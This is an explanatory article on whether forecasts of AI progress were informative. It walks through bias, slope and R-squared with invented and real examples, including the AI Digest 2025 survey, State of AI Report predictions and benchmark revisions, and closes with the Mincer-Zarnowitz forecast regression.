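# How to test whether forecasts of AI progress were informative

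## What makes a forecast informative, and how that differs from being accurate

Forecasts of AI progress are claims about how capable AI systems will be, how much money they will earn or when they will reach some milestone. Researchers, companies and hobbyists publish many of them, and some can now be checked against what happened. Measuring how far off they were isn't enough to show whether they were informative, because a forecaster can come close on every question while knowing almost nothing, or know something and still miss them all.

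Many of these forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a system's score is the percentage it solves. The state-of-the-art score on a given date is the best score any system has reached by then. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some general level of ability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

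### Numbers, probabilities and dates

A forecast can be a number, a probability or a date. A survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast the events of 2025, included all three, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers with the results. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The median respondent gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, which it did. Half the respondents expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030.

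A forecast of a number can be wrong by a little or a lot. A probability of 60% is neither right nor wrong about a single event, so judging a forecaster's probabilities takes many of them, and scores designed for the purpose. A forecast of when AGI will arrive can't be checked yet, and people disagree about what would count as AGI. Epoch AI quotes the survey's definition as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whereas the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines it as AIs that beat humans at every *cognitive* task. Robots would have to be able to lay bricks to meet the first definition, but not the second. Sarma and colleagues say that AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts against which to check its probabilities. Forecasts of benchmark scores and revenues do resolve, often within a year, so most of the usable evidence comes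 from them.

### Three forecasters and four benchmarks

Numerical forecasts are the easiest case. In an invented example, three forecasters predict scores on four benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 100. The low forecaster always predicts 20 points below the outcome. The flat forecaster predicts 60 for every benchmark. The wide forecaster has a fair idea of which benchmarks will score high and which low, but exaggerates the differences.

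| | Outcome | Low | Flat | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Benchmark B | 55 | 35 | 60 | 60 |
| Benchmark C | 65 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Benchmark D | 70 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Average | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Bias | | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of error | | 20 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Slope | | 1 | none | 0.5 |
| R-squared | | 1 | none | 0.8 |

Bias is the average of forecast minus outcome. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a forecaster can have no bias and still miss badly each time. Accuracy is closeness to the outcome, shown in the table as the average size of the error, ignoring its sign. Forecasts are informative if they are high where the outcomes are high and low where the outcomes are low.

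By bias and by accuracy the low forecaster is the worst of the three. Yet these forecasts have the four benchmarks in the right order and with exactly the right gaps between them, and anyone who noticed the habit could add 20 and have four perfect forecasts. The flat forecaster has no bias and a fairly small error, but a reader who wants to know which benchmark will end up highest learns nothing. (The flat forecaster did get one thing right, the general level of 60. That is a single fact, and one set of forecasts gives a single chance to check it.)

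The wide and flat forecasters miss by the same number of points on each of the four benchmarks (10, 5, 5 and 10). Any measure based only on the size of the errors therefore gives them the same score, even though one of them clearly knew more about the benchmarks.

Meteorologists, who have checked forecasts for longer than anyone in AI, have separate names for these properties. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists nine attributes of a forecast's quality, including bias and accuracy. Two others are "association", the strength of the straight-line relationship between forecasts and observations, and "resolution", the ability to sort events into groups that turn out differently. The group notes that forecasts can have resolution even when they are wrong. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) similarly divides a forecaster's error in probability forecasts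 into bias, missing information and noise.

### Correlation, slope and R-squared

Correlation can measure how informative forecasts were. On a chart with one point for each benchmark, the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, correlation describes how closely the points follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 1 the points lie exactly on a rising line, and at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one. Near 0, knowing the forecast doesn't help predict the outcome, unless the two are related in some way other than a straight line.

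A regression line is the straight line that fits the points best, in the sense that the squared vertical distances from the points to the line add up to as little as possible. For the wide forecaster the line is

outcome = 30 + 0.5 × forecast.

The 0.5 is the slope. When this forecaster's number is 10 points higher, the outcome is on average 5 points higher, so the forecasts are spread twice as widely as they should be. The low forecaster's line is outcome = 20 + 1 × forecast. A slope of 1 means that differences between forecasts can be taken at face value, and adding 20 corrects the bias. *Common Verification Methods*, a chapter for weather forecasters, points out that if the slope is 0, the average of the observations predicts just as well as the forecasts do. No line can be fitted for the flat forecaster, because all four forecasts are 60 and there are no differences between them to compare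 with the outcomes.

R-squared is the share of the variation in outcomes that the line accounts for. The outcomes in the table lie 10, 5, 5 and 10 points from their average of 60, and the squares of these distances add up to 250. The wide forecaster's line gives 50, 60, 60 and 70, so it misses by 0, 5, 5 and 0, and the squares of these misses add up to 50. The line accounts for the other 200 of the 250, so R-squared is 0.8. With a single set of forecasts, R-squared is also the square of the correlation, which here is about 0.89. Squaring removes the correlation's sign, so a forecaster whose forecasts had a correlation of -1 with outcomes would also have an R-squared of 1, which is why it makes sense to read R-squared together with the slope.

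Slope and R-squared measure different things. Suppose the wide forecaster halves each forecast's distance from 60, giving 50, 60, 60 and 70. The slope rises to 1 and the average error falls from 7.5 points to 2.5, but R-squared stays at 0.8 because the forecasts contain the same information as before. Stretching or shrinking these distances can't help the flat forecaster, whose forecasts are all the same.

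The weather chapter has a less tidy example, with two sets of temperature forecasts for the same ten days. Both sets run 0.8 °C too warm on average, but the average size of the error is 2.8 °C in the first and works out at 6.4 °C in the second. Fitting lines to the chapter's figures gives an R-squared of about 0.84 for the first set and 0.26 for the second, so forecasts with identical bias can differ greatly in how useful they are. According to the chapter, even swapping the winter and summer forecasts would leave the bias for the year unchanged.

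The usual reason for treating bias leniently is that it is easy to see and remove. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018), a study of stock analysts' earnings forecasts, gives this practical reason for separating bias from other kinds of inaccuracy, but also reports, with some surprise, that bias was widespread among the analysts. A correction only helps if the bias persists, and it may do harm if the bias has changed since it was estimated. Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (a median forecast of $16 billion against an outcome of $30.4 billion) but overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem (2% against about 0.6%), so no single correction would have fixed both errors.

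An informative forecast must also improve on predictions made from what was already known. Suppose the four invented benchmarks had scores of 30, 35, 45 and 50 on the day of the forecast. Then the low forecaster merely copied those starting scores. The R-squared is still 1, but the starting scores alone would have given the same result. As forecasts of the gain, the low forecaster's numbers are all 0, which makes this a flat forecaster.

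### Why a count of hits is not enough

A high share of correct forecasts doesn't show that the forecasts were informative. This matters for AI because many AI forecasts claim that some event will happen, and these are usually checked by counting how many came true. In 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would occur in a given district within a given period of hours, and 96.6% of them were correct (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

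Finley's forecasts were informative. A tornado occurred on 28 of the 100 occasions when he forecast one, and on 23 of the 2,703 occasions (less than 1%) when he forecast none. Gilbert calculated that someone scattering 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions, 51 of which had tornadoes, would expect about 1.8 hits. Because tornadoes are so rare, Finley's hit rate of 28% was impressive even though his overall score of 96.6% correct was not.

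The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is the best-kept public record of event forecasts about AI, and it has the same problem. Each edition ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. Of the ten graded in the 2026 edition, 2 were hits, 5 were partials (right in direction but failing some specific condition) and 3 were misses. Of all 69 forecasts graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials.

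Whether a 48% hit rate is good depends on how hard the events were to predict; it would be extraordinary for tornadoes and dreadful for sunrises. The State of AI Report rejects the coin flip as a benchmark and notes that predicting nothing unusual would score well without being informative. According to its full scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027*, at least four of the 33 hits were forecasts that things would stay roughly as they were, including that Nvidia's challengers would make no real dent in its position and that global AI governance would not get far beyond voluntary commitments. Forecasts like these score well until something changes. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year, where someone who says zero may have a better record for decades than someone who says 2%.

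The breakdown by subject has the same weakness. With half credit for partly correct forecasts, the report's editions from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on industry and 38% on geopolitics. The report treats this gap as a sign of where its forecasting is strong and weak. That may be right, but the industry forecasts may also have been easier, and there were only four on geopolitics.

The missing piece is a probability for each event, written down beforehand. For the ten forecasts graded in 2026, *2025 state of ai report and predictions*, a post from October 2025, recorded probabilities from two AI models, GPT-5-Pro and Claude Sonnet. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of hits, which is 3.4 for GPT-5-Pro (the post says 3.1) and 2.5 for Sonnet. Whether the year's forecasts did better than expected depends on how the partial hits are counted. The two full hits alone fall short of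 both figures, but counting each partial as half a hit brings the total to 4.5, which exceeds both.

The probabilities also vary between forecasts, and this variation can be informative. On average, both models gave higher probabilities to the forecasts that came closer to being true. GPT-5-Pro's probabilities averaged 48% for hits, 37% for partial hits and 19% for misses, while Sonnet's averaged 42.5%, 27% and 10%. This is weak evidence because there were only ten events and two clear hits, but unlike a count of hits, it helps test whether the forecasts were informative.

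Judging in hindsight how difficult a forecast was is less reliable than recording a probability when the forecast is made. In 2024 the State of AI Report forecast that an open-source model would surpass o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on a range of benchmarks, and DeepSeek's R1 soon did. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* names this as its best call by degree of difficulty, but the October 2025 post describes it as an easy one.

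### The order of work

An evaluation of real forecasts has six steps, and the order matters because mistakes in the early ones spoil everything after them.

1. Fix the record: the exact wording of each forecast, its date, the starting score and the rule that decides the outcome. In the October 2025 post, one of the ten forecasts has President Trump issuing an unconstitutional order against state AI laws; on the State of AI Report's scorecard the Supreme Court also has to find it unconstitutional, which is much less likely to happen within a year.
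2. Regress outcomes on forecasts. This is the line from the invented table, applied to real targets, and economists have a standard version of it.
3. Choose a scale. The AI Digest survey covered a benchmark that ended the year at 1.13, another that ended at 80.9% and a revenue of $30.4 billion. Put those on one chart as they stand and the units decide the result.
4. Compare the forecasts with simple rules, such as no change or a continued trend, to catch anyone who only copied the starting scores.
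5. Count the independent outcomes. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because one underlying ability drives them all, and five such outcomes are worth fewer than five separate ones.
6. Test whether luck could explain the result. With only four targets it often can: even if the outcomes are independent, forecasts that have nothing to do with them will reach the wide forecaster's R-squared of 0.8 about one time in ten.

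## Collecting the forecasts and fixing the outcomes

For every target, an evaluation needs a starting score, a forecast and an outcome. Each often has several candidate values, and an evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the results can unintentionally make a forecaster look better or worse.

### What to record, and when

The forecast itself is the easiest part to record, as long as nobody edits the entry afterwards. A revised forecast counts as a new forecast with a new date. Dates matter because later forecasters know more. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a public log of forecasts by experts, AI systems and users of the forecasting site Metaculus, dates one AI system's forecasts 16 June and another's 7 to 27 July. Comparing the two systems without considering those dates would favour the second.

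The record should also include the information the forecaster was looking at. Survey organisers usually give respondents some background, such as the current best score, and many respondents reason from it. If that background was wrong, the organisers are responsible for part of the resulting error.

The evaluator should write the resolution rule before looking at any results. "The best score by 31 December" is too vague. The evaluator should also specify how many attempts a system may make at each problem, whether its computing may cost more than a human expert's time, whether a score counts if the company selling the system measured it, and how to treat a model released in December but first tested in January.

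The evaluator keeps questions that never resolve on the list and records why they didn't. These questions can't go into a regression, but readers need to see how many there were because they may differ from the questions that did resolve. When an outcome or a rule changes, the evaluator adds a dated entry and leaves the old one in place. Bright Line Watch marks the questions that changed after the forecasts and dates each resolution or cancellation by the day Metaculus recorded it, which can be later than the event.

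### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* is one of the few sets of AI forecasts with written rules, a common resolution date and several numerical targets. AI Digest invited people to "pre-register" their expectations between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) say in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they promoted the survey through AI Digest's mailing list, its Twitter account and their own networks. Of the 421 respondents, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, so they don't represent the public or AI researchers.

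Of the eleven questions, five were about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its own models, one about revenue and one about public opinion. All were optional, and the number of answers ranged from 317 for revenue to 380 for the first benchmark.

Three of the benchmarks need introducing. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 matches the code that the system starts with and 1 matches a strong human solution, so scores above 1 are possible. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has 369 everyday computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. Epoch AI published the results:

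| Target | Starting score | Starting score after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | – | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

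Each respondent gave a median forecast, and the table shows the median of those. Individual answers are private by default, so an outsider mostly has to treat these medians as the forecasts of one person with six numerical targets (seven with public opinion). The forecasts and outcomes were all above the starting scores, but how informative the forecasts look in a regression depends heavily on the scale.

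### Starting scores that moved

In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported much higher scores on two of the benchmarks. The AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, ranked 138 people who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it.

The date of each forecast matters most for FrontierMath, where the median forecast of 40% looks almost perfect. According to Epoch AI, the median before o3 was about 30 points too low, and the median after o3 was about 10 points too high. The overall median was within a point of the outcome because it pooled the two groups. Treating them as separate forecasting rounds, with starting scores of 2% and 24%, would be fairer to both and would remove the apparent success.

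The new starting score for SWE-bench Verified is unclear. Binksmith and colleagues exclude o3's 71.7% because the model tried each problem five times and only the best attempt was kept. The survey's rule allowed only one attempt, since human programmers don't see the marking tests while they work. The best eligible score rose from 55% to 62% in December. Epoch AI nevertheless lists the 71.7%, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* uses 72% as the starting score when assessing AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the organisation published in 2025.

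The choice of baseline changes the result. With a baseline of 55%, the median respondent expected a gain of 33 points, and the actual gain was 25.9 points, or 78% of the expected gain. That share is 73% with a baseline of 62%, and 56% with a baseline of 71.7%.

The organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already recorded 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. Respondents underestimated the final score by 20 points, and giving them the 45% figure might have narrowed that gap.

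The $4.7 billion revenue figure was out of date. It consisted of $3.6 billion for OpenAI, reported in August 2024, $1 billion that Anthropic expected to reach by the end of the year, and $0.1 billion for xAI. Epoch AI now estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $6.4 billion in revenue at the end of 2024. The median respondent predicted that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. Starting from $6.4 billion, that growth would have given about $22 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, so the old figure explains only part of the miss.

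Some respondents also misunderstood the question. "Annualised revenue" here means one month's revenue times twelve, which for a fast-growing company is much more than it earned over the year. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, says on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she took it to mean the year's total. She doubts that this affected her answer of about $17 billion, since she had probably multiplied the figure the organisers gave her. Epoch AI found that, of the 33 written explanations on this question, nine clearly used annualised revenue, two clearly used the full-year total and 22 were too vague to tell.

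A wrong starting score is especially misleading when an evaluator compares predicted gains with actual gains. If the starting score is 10 points too low, both gains are 10 points too large. On a chart of several targets, this error moves the affected target up and to the right, which can make the forecasts look more informative than they were.

New results will keep arriving while surveys are open. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026 and asked about the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. Respondents saw a starting figure of 1.5 hours, but a new model was added to the results on 8 May, near the end of the survey. The practical remedy is to record the time of each answer and the version of the question the respondent saw.

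### Outcomes that moved

OSWorld shows how much a late correction can matter. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3%, then changed it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The change doubled the median respondent's error, from 6.3 points to 12.6. It also moved the best AI score from below the human success rate of 72.4% to just above it, so the answer to a yes-or-no question about whether AI would match humans on OSWorld would have changed from no to yes. The revision also mattered for Manifold's play-money prediction market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, which used AI Digest's figure. The winning range was 70–80%, which includes the revised figure but not the original one.

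Even 72.6% is hard to compare with the starting score of 24.5%, because OSWorld's developers keep changing the test. An update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, and about 10% of them depend on live web data.

The RE-Bench question asked for the best score on the original seven tasks, but the outcome of 1.13 is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. Estimates of the highest possible score range from 1.25 on one task to 2.53 on another, so the average ceiling for a set of five could be from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing. A score of 1.13 is therefore not quite the number that respondents were forecasting. A benchmark's best score also covers only the systems that somebody tested, and Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which were not tested, might have done better.

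The Cybench problem is smaller. Planned Obsolescence notes that Anthropic rebuilt 39 of the 40 tasks and that its model Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. The score on all 40 would be 80% or 82.5%, depending on the missing task, and neither would change any conclusion.

The earlier and later FrontierMath scores came from different organizations. OpenAI reported the 24% for o3, while Epoch AI, whose scores are often lower, reported the 40.7%. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was about 18.7%, so the best score rose by about 22 points after o3 on Epoch AI's measurements alone, compared with 16.7 points when the two sources are mixed.

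The revenue outcome mixes two kinds of accounting. When customers buy access through a cloud provider such as Amazon, OpenAI counts only its share as revenue and Anthropic counts the full price, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. The organisers also said they would estimate how much of xAI's revenue came from AI, because xAI bought the social network X during 2025.

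The rule for the public opinion forecast didn't specify which months of Gallup's monthly poll to use. Epoch AI's 0.6% is an average over several months, while Cotra's 1% is for December 2025 alone. The median forecast of 2% was too high either way, at about three times the first figure and twice the second.

OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, which created a different problem for the four questions on its risk ratings. The new system has no category for persuasion, so the question about whether that rating would rise to high, to which the median respondent gave 40%, has no outcome. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would also go unresolved, because the new system treats these risks differently, but in the final results it resolved as "yes". The median respondent had given that outcome only 30%.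 In the only two other risk questions that resolved, the median respondent had correctly thought a rise more likely than not, so leaving out the weapons question would have made the record on risk ratings look perfect.

There is no sign that anyone made these decisions to make the forecasters look better. Eli Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he decided the outcomes and chose the scoring method. But there were many judgement calls for only eleven questions. An evaluator who can't settle one of them should run the analysis with each plausible value and report whether the conclusion changes.

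### When the measuring instrument changes

Benchmarks get new versions, and a forecast made on one version may resolve on another. For example, METR, the research organisation behind RE-Bench, also measures the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a system completes 50% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a new version of this measure.

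Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the two versions using the seven systems in his sample that had scores on both. He fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the new score from the logarithm of the old one. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every system's time horizon by the same amount, leaving the rate of growth unchanged. Costa got a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. With that slope, a system whose horizon was twice another's on the old version would have about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one.

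This would distort the evaluation of growth forecasts. A time horizon that doubled every six months on the old version would double about every five months on the new one, even though the AI systems were the same. Someone who had correctly forecast a six-month doubling time on the old version would appear to have underestimated progress.

Seven systems aren't many, and the interval only just excludes 1. The slope stays between 1.126 and 1.275 when any one system is left out, so the result doesn't depend on any single one. But Costa's method treats the old scores as exact, which they aren't, and he estimates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 systems. His paper is also a single-author preprint. The result is a good reason to check whether two versions agree, but 1.206 is too uncertain to use as a conversion factor.

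Costa's wider audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, of which 27 are closed and 35 are open-weight (anyone can download them). He wanted to forecast capabilities from training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, but couldn't because only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026, and none of the open-weight systems had a time horizon.

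He also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in his sample, or 73.2%, came from METR's time horizon programme. If METR's tasks or methods have a flaw, all 52 could share it. The sample has METR figures for 26 systems, each at both 50% and 80% success, which would account for all 52. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to about 58%. Costa says the systems are a selection, not a census, so neither percentage describes AI measurement as a whole.

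Correcting a benchmark can cause as much difficulty as releasing a new version. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch AI published a corrected set of problems after finding errors in 42% of the whole benchmark. The 40.7% in the survey table comes from the uncorrected problems. A score on the corrected set may measure mathematical ability better, but it isn't what respondents were forecasting at the end of 2024.

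SWE-bench Verified fared worse. OpenAI examined 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The news site The Decoder reported the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Epoch AI had been puzzled that scores for 2025 stopped at 80.9%, but had doubted that faulty problems were the cause because earlier analyses suggested an error rate of only 5–10%. The audit makes faulty problems a more plausible cause but doesn't settle the matter. Epoch AI had also found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so models must have passed some of the faulty ones. OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which may be how they passed.

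To check the forecast of 88% as written, the evaluator should keep the outcome at 80.9%, the score on the benchmark as it stood at the end of 2025. The evaluator can record the later findings next to it and use them to help explain whether the forecast was too optimistic about AI or about the test. Replacing outcomes only where a correction happens to be available would leave a data set in which only some targets follow the original rule.

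### The survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026 and resolves based on the situation at 31 December 2026. It again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and adds a question on how much AI speeds up work. Several of the new questions rely less on any single test or poll result.

One asks for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one number. This avoids relying on a single benchmark that could run out of hard questions, but Epoch AI can add benchmarks or rescale the index at any time. Under the rules reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, the question is resolved using the latest official scores at the end of the year. If the meaning of the scores has changed, Lifland may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous.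 He may also count 2026 models whose results arrive after the deadline. The rules explicitly cover problems that the organisers of the first survey had to settle as they arose, but they leave a lot to one person's judgement.

Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* now covers public opinion, using a YouGov poll on whether Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It gives the exact formula for net sentiment and lists the acceptable wordings of the poll question. Opinion on AI itself should be more informative to evaluators than the fraction of a percent of Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem.

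Another new question asks how quickly METR's time horizon is doubling. The answer comes from a line through all the record-setting models of the preceding twelve months, so one lucky measurement counts for less than it would if the question asked only for the highest score. If METR releases a new set of tasks of comparable difficulty, the question will resolve on that set, according to Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*

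METR may run out of tasks long enough to measure the best models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks, and METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was already at least 16 hours. The rule would still produce an answer if METR stopped publishing results. One trader on Manifold calculated that if the last result had been for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, the answer would have been 3.7 months, even though most of the twelve months it covered were in 2025.

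## Regressing outcomes on forecasts

Economists have used the same regression to evaluate forecasts since the 1960s. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, studied predictions of the US economy for 1953 to 1963 by business economists, banks and financial magazines. They plotted each outcome against its forecast and fitted the line

y = a + b × f + e

where y is the outcome and f the forecast. The slope is b, and the intercept a is where the line puts the outcome when the forecast is 0. The residual e is the vertical distance from a point to the line. For the invented wide forecaster in the first section, a was 30 and b was 0.5.

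If every forecast were perfect, all the points would lie on the line y = f, so a would be 0 and b would be 1. Real forecasters can't know everything that will affect an outcome, but if they make the best use of what they know, a and b are still 0 and 1.

### Why the ideal slope is 1

The forecast that minimises expected squared error is the conditional expectation, which is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is given what the forecaster knows. If a forecast f is the conditional expectation of the outcome y, then the error, y − f, must average 0 in every situation the forecaster can recognise. If the error averaged 5 points in one of those situations, the forecaster should have expected an outcome 5 points higher there, so f would not be the conditional expectation.

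It follows that the errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts, since the forecaster always knows the forecast. The slope of a regression line is the covariance of forecast and outcome divided by the variance of the forecast. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Covariance is the average product of two variables' distances from their means.) Because y = f + error,

b = cov(f, y) / var(f) = [var(f) + cov(f, error)] / var(f) = 1.

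The last step works because cov(f, error) is 0. The line also passes through the point where forecast and outcome are both average, so a equals the average outcome minus b times the average forecast. When b = 1 and the errors average 0, a is 0.

The same reasoning gives var(y) = var(f) + var(error), so ideal forecasts vary less than outcomes do. A forecaster who knows little about what distinguishes one benchmark from another should give similar numbers for all of them. For ideal forecasts, R-squared is var(f) / var(y), which is small if the forecaster knows little and close to 1 if the forecaster knows nearly everything. Mincer and Zarnowitz point out that forecasters who predict smaller changes than occur may therefore be doing nothing wrong.

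Finding a = 0 and b = 1 doesn't show that a forecaster used all the information they had. Someone who forecast benchmark scores only from the year each benchmark came out could get this result while ignoring almost everything worth knowing, provided the forecasts were suitably close together. Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, distinguish full optimality, which requires using everything the forecaster knew, from "autocalibration", which requires only that a reader who has nothing but the forecasts should take them at face value. The regression checks for autocalibration. R-squared helps to show how useful the forecasts are.

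### Reading the slope

A slope between 0 and 1 means that the forecasts are too widely spread, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close together. At 0 they contain no linear information about the outcomes, and below 0 higher forecasts go with lower outcomes. "Too widely" is relative to what the forecaster knew, as another formula for the slope makes clear:

b = correlation × (standard deviation of outcomes / standard deviation of forecasts).

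Regressing outcomes on forecasts gives a slope of 1 only if the forecasts' standard deviation equals the outcomes' standard deviation multiplied by the correlation between the two. If the correlation is 0.5, for example, the forecasts' standard deviation must be half that of the outcomes.

In the 1969 study, for example, one group's forecasts of annual changes in US industrial production had a standard deviation of 5.0 index points, compared with 8.6 for the actual changes. The slope was 1.30, so the forecasts looked too cautious, although with eleven years of data Mincer and Zarnowitz couldn't distinguish 1.30 from 1. The group's forecasts of changes in business investment also had a smaller standard deviation than the outcomes ($2.2 billion against $3.5 billion). But their correlation with the outcomes was only about 0.54, and the slope was 0.83, so they still varied slightly too much for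 how well they tracked the outcomes.

In that study, all nine sets of forecasts of *levels*, such as next year's national output, had slopes below 1, and eight of the nine were between 0.91 and 0.97. For forecasts of *changes* from the previous year, eight of the nine slopes were below 1, and the lowest was 0.50.

### Noise lowers the slope

A slope below 1 can result from a forecaster who exaggerates or from random error in the forecasts. Suppose, for simplicity, that each forecast equals the outcome plus noise, that the noise is unrelated to the outcome, and that each has a variance of 100. The covariance of forecast and outcome is 100, because the noise adds nothing to it. The variance of the forecasts is 100 + 100 = 200. The slope is the covariance divided by this variance, which is 100 / 200 = 0.5.

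Four equally likely cases are enough to see this:

| Outcome | Noise | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −10 | 40 |
| 50 | +10 | 60 |
| 70 | −10 | 60 |
| 70 | +10 | 80 |

When the forecast is 40, the outcome is 50. When it is 60, the outcome averages 60, and when it is 80, the outcome is 70. The outcome therefore rises 10 points for each 20-point rise in the forecast. The highest forecasts are the ones that noise happened to push up, so a reader who sees a forecast of 80 should expect an outcome below 80, even though this forecaster does not tend to exaggerate.

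The slope is var(signal) / [var(signal) + var(noise)]. With a signal variance of 100, the slope is 0.8 if the noise variance is 25, 0.5 if it is 100, and 0.25 if it is 300. Averaging the forecasts of four people whose noise is independent would cut the noise variance from 100 to 25. The median forecast of several hundred survey respondents should therefore have a slope closer to 1 than a typical respondent's forecasts do. Pooling doesn't remove errors that respondents share, such as those caused by a wrong figure in the survey's background material.

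Errors in the starting score can also act as noise. Mincer and Zarnowitz calculated each predicted change from the starting figure that forecasters had at the time, and each actual change from a later figure for the same starting point. Any mistake in the first figure therefore affected only the predicted change, and Mincer and Zarnowitz give this as one reason why the slopes for changes were so low. If an evaluator instead subtracts the same wrong starting score from both forecast and outcome, as in the case described in the previous section, the mistake pulls the slope towards 1.

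### Why the outcome goes on the left

The usual regression, of outcomes on forecasts, estimates what outcome to expect after seeing a given forecast. The reverse regression estimates the average forecast for targets that ended up at a given level. Mincer and Zarnowitz chose the first because forecasts are meant to predict outcomes and are available before them.

The two regressions can lead to opposite conclusions. In the table above, the forecasts for outcomes of 50 average 50, and the forecasts for outcomes of 70 average 70, so the reverse slope is 1 and the noisy forecaster looks flawless. Suppose instead that an ideal forecaster predicts 50 or 70, and an unforeseeable event then moves the outcome 10 points up or down. The usual slope is 1, as it should be. But the forecasts that preceded outcomes of 40, 60 and 80 average 50, 60 and 70, so the reverse slope is 0.5 and the ideal forecaster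 seems too timid.

People often make the mistake of sorting targets by outcome, even when they don't run a regression. For example, an evaluator might pick out the benchmarks that rose the most and find that forecasts for them were too low. Even ideal forecasts would usually be too low for those benchmarks, because they rose the most partly through unforeseeable good luck.

### Testing whether a is 0 and b is 1

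In a small sample a and b will differ from 0 and 1 by chance, even for an ideal forecaster. Mincer and Zarnowitz's joint test asks whether the two together differ by more than chance would explain. The evaluator adds up the squared distances of the outcomes from the line y = f, then does the same for the fitted line. Call the totals S₀ and S₁. S₁ can't be larger, because least squares makes it as small as possible. With n forecasts, the test statistic is

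F = [(S₀ − S₁) / 2] / [S₁ / (n − 2)].

A large F means the fitted line matches the outcomes much better than the forecasts themselves do. The p-value is the probability of an F at least this large if the true values are a = 0 and b = 1. When the test rejects those values, separate tests can check the average error and the slope. Most of the forecasts in the 1969 study failed the test, mainly because of bias, since the forecasters had underestimated national output and consumption.

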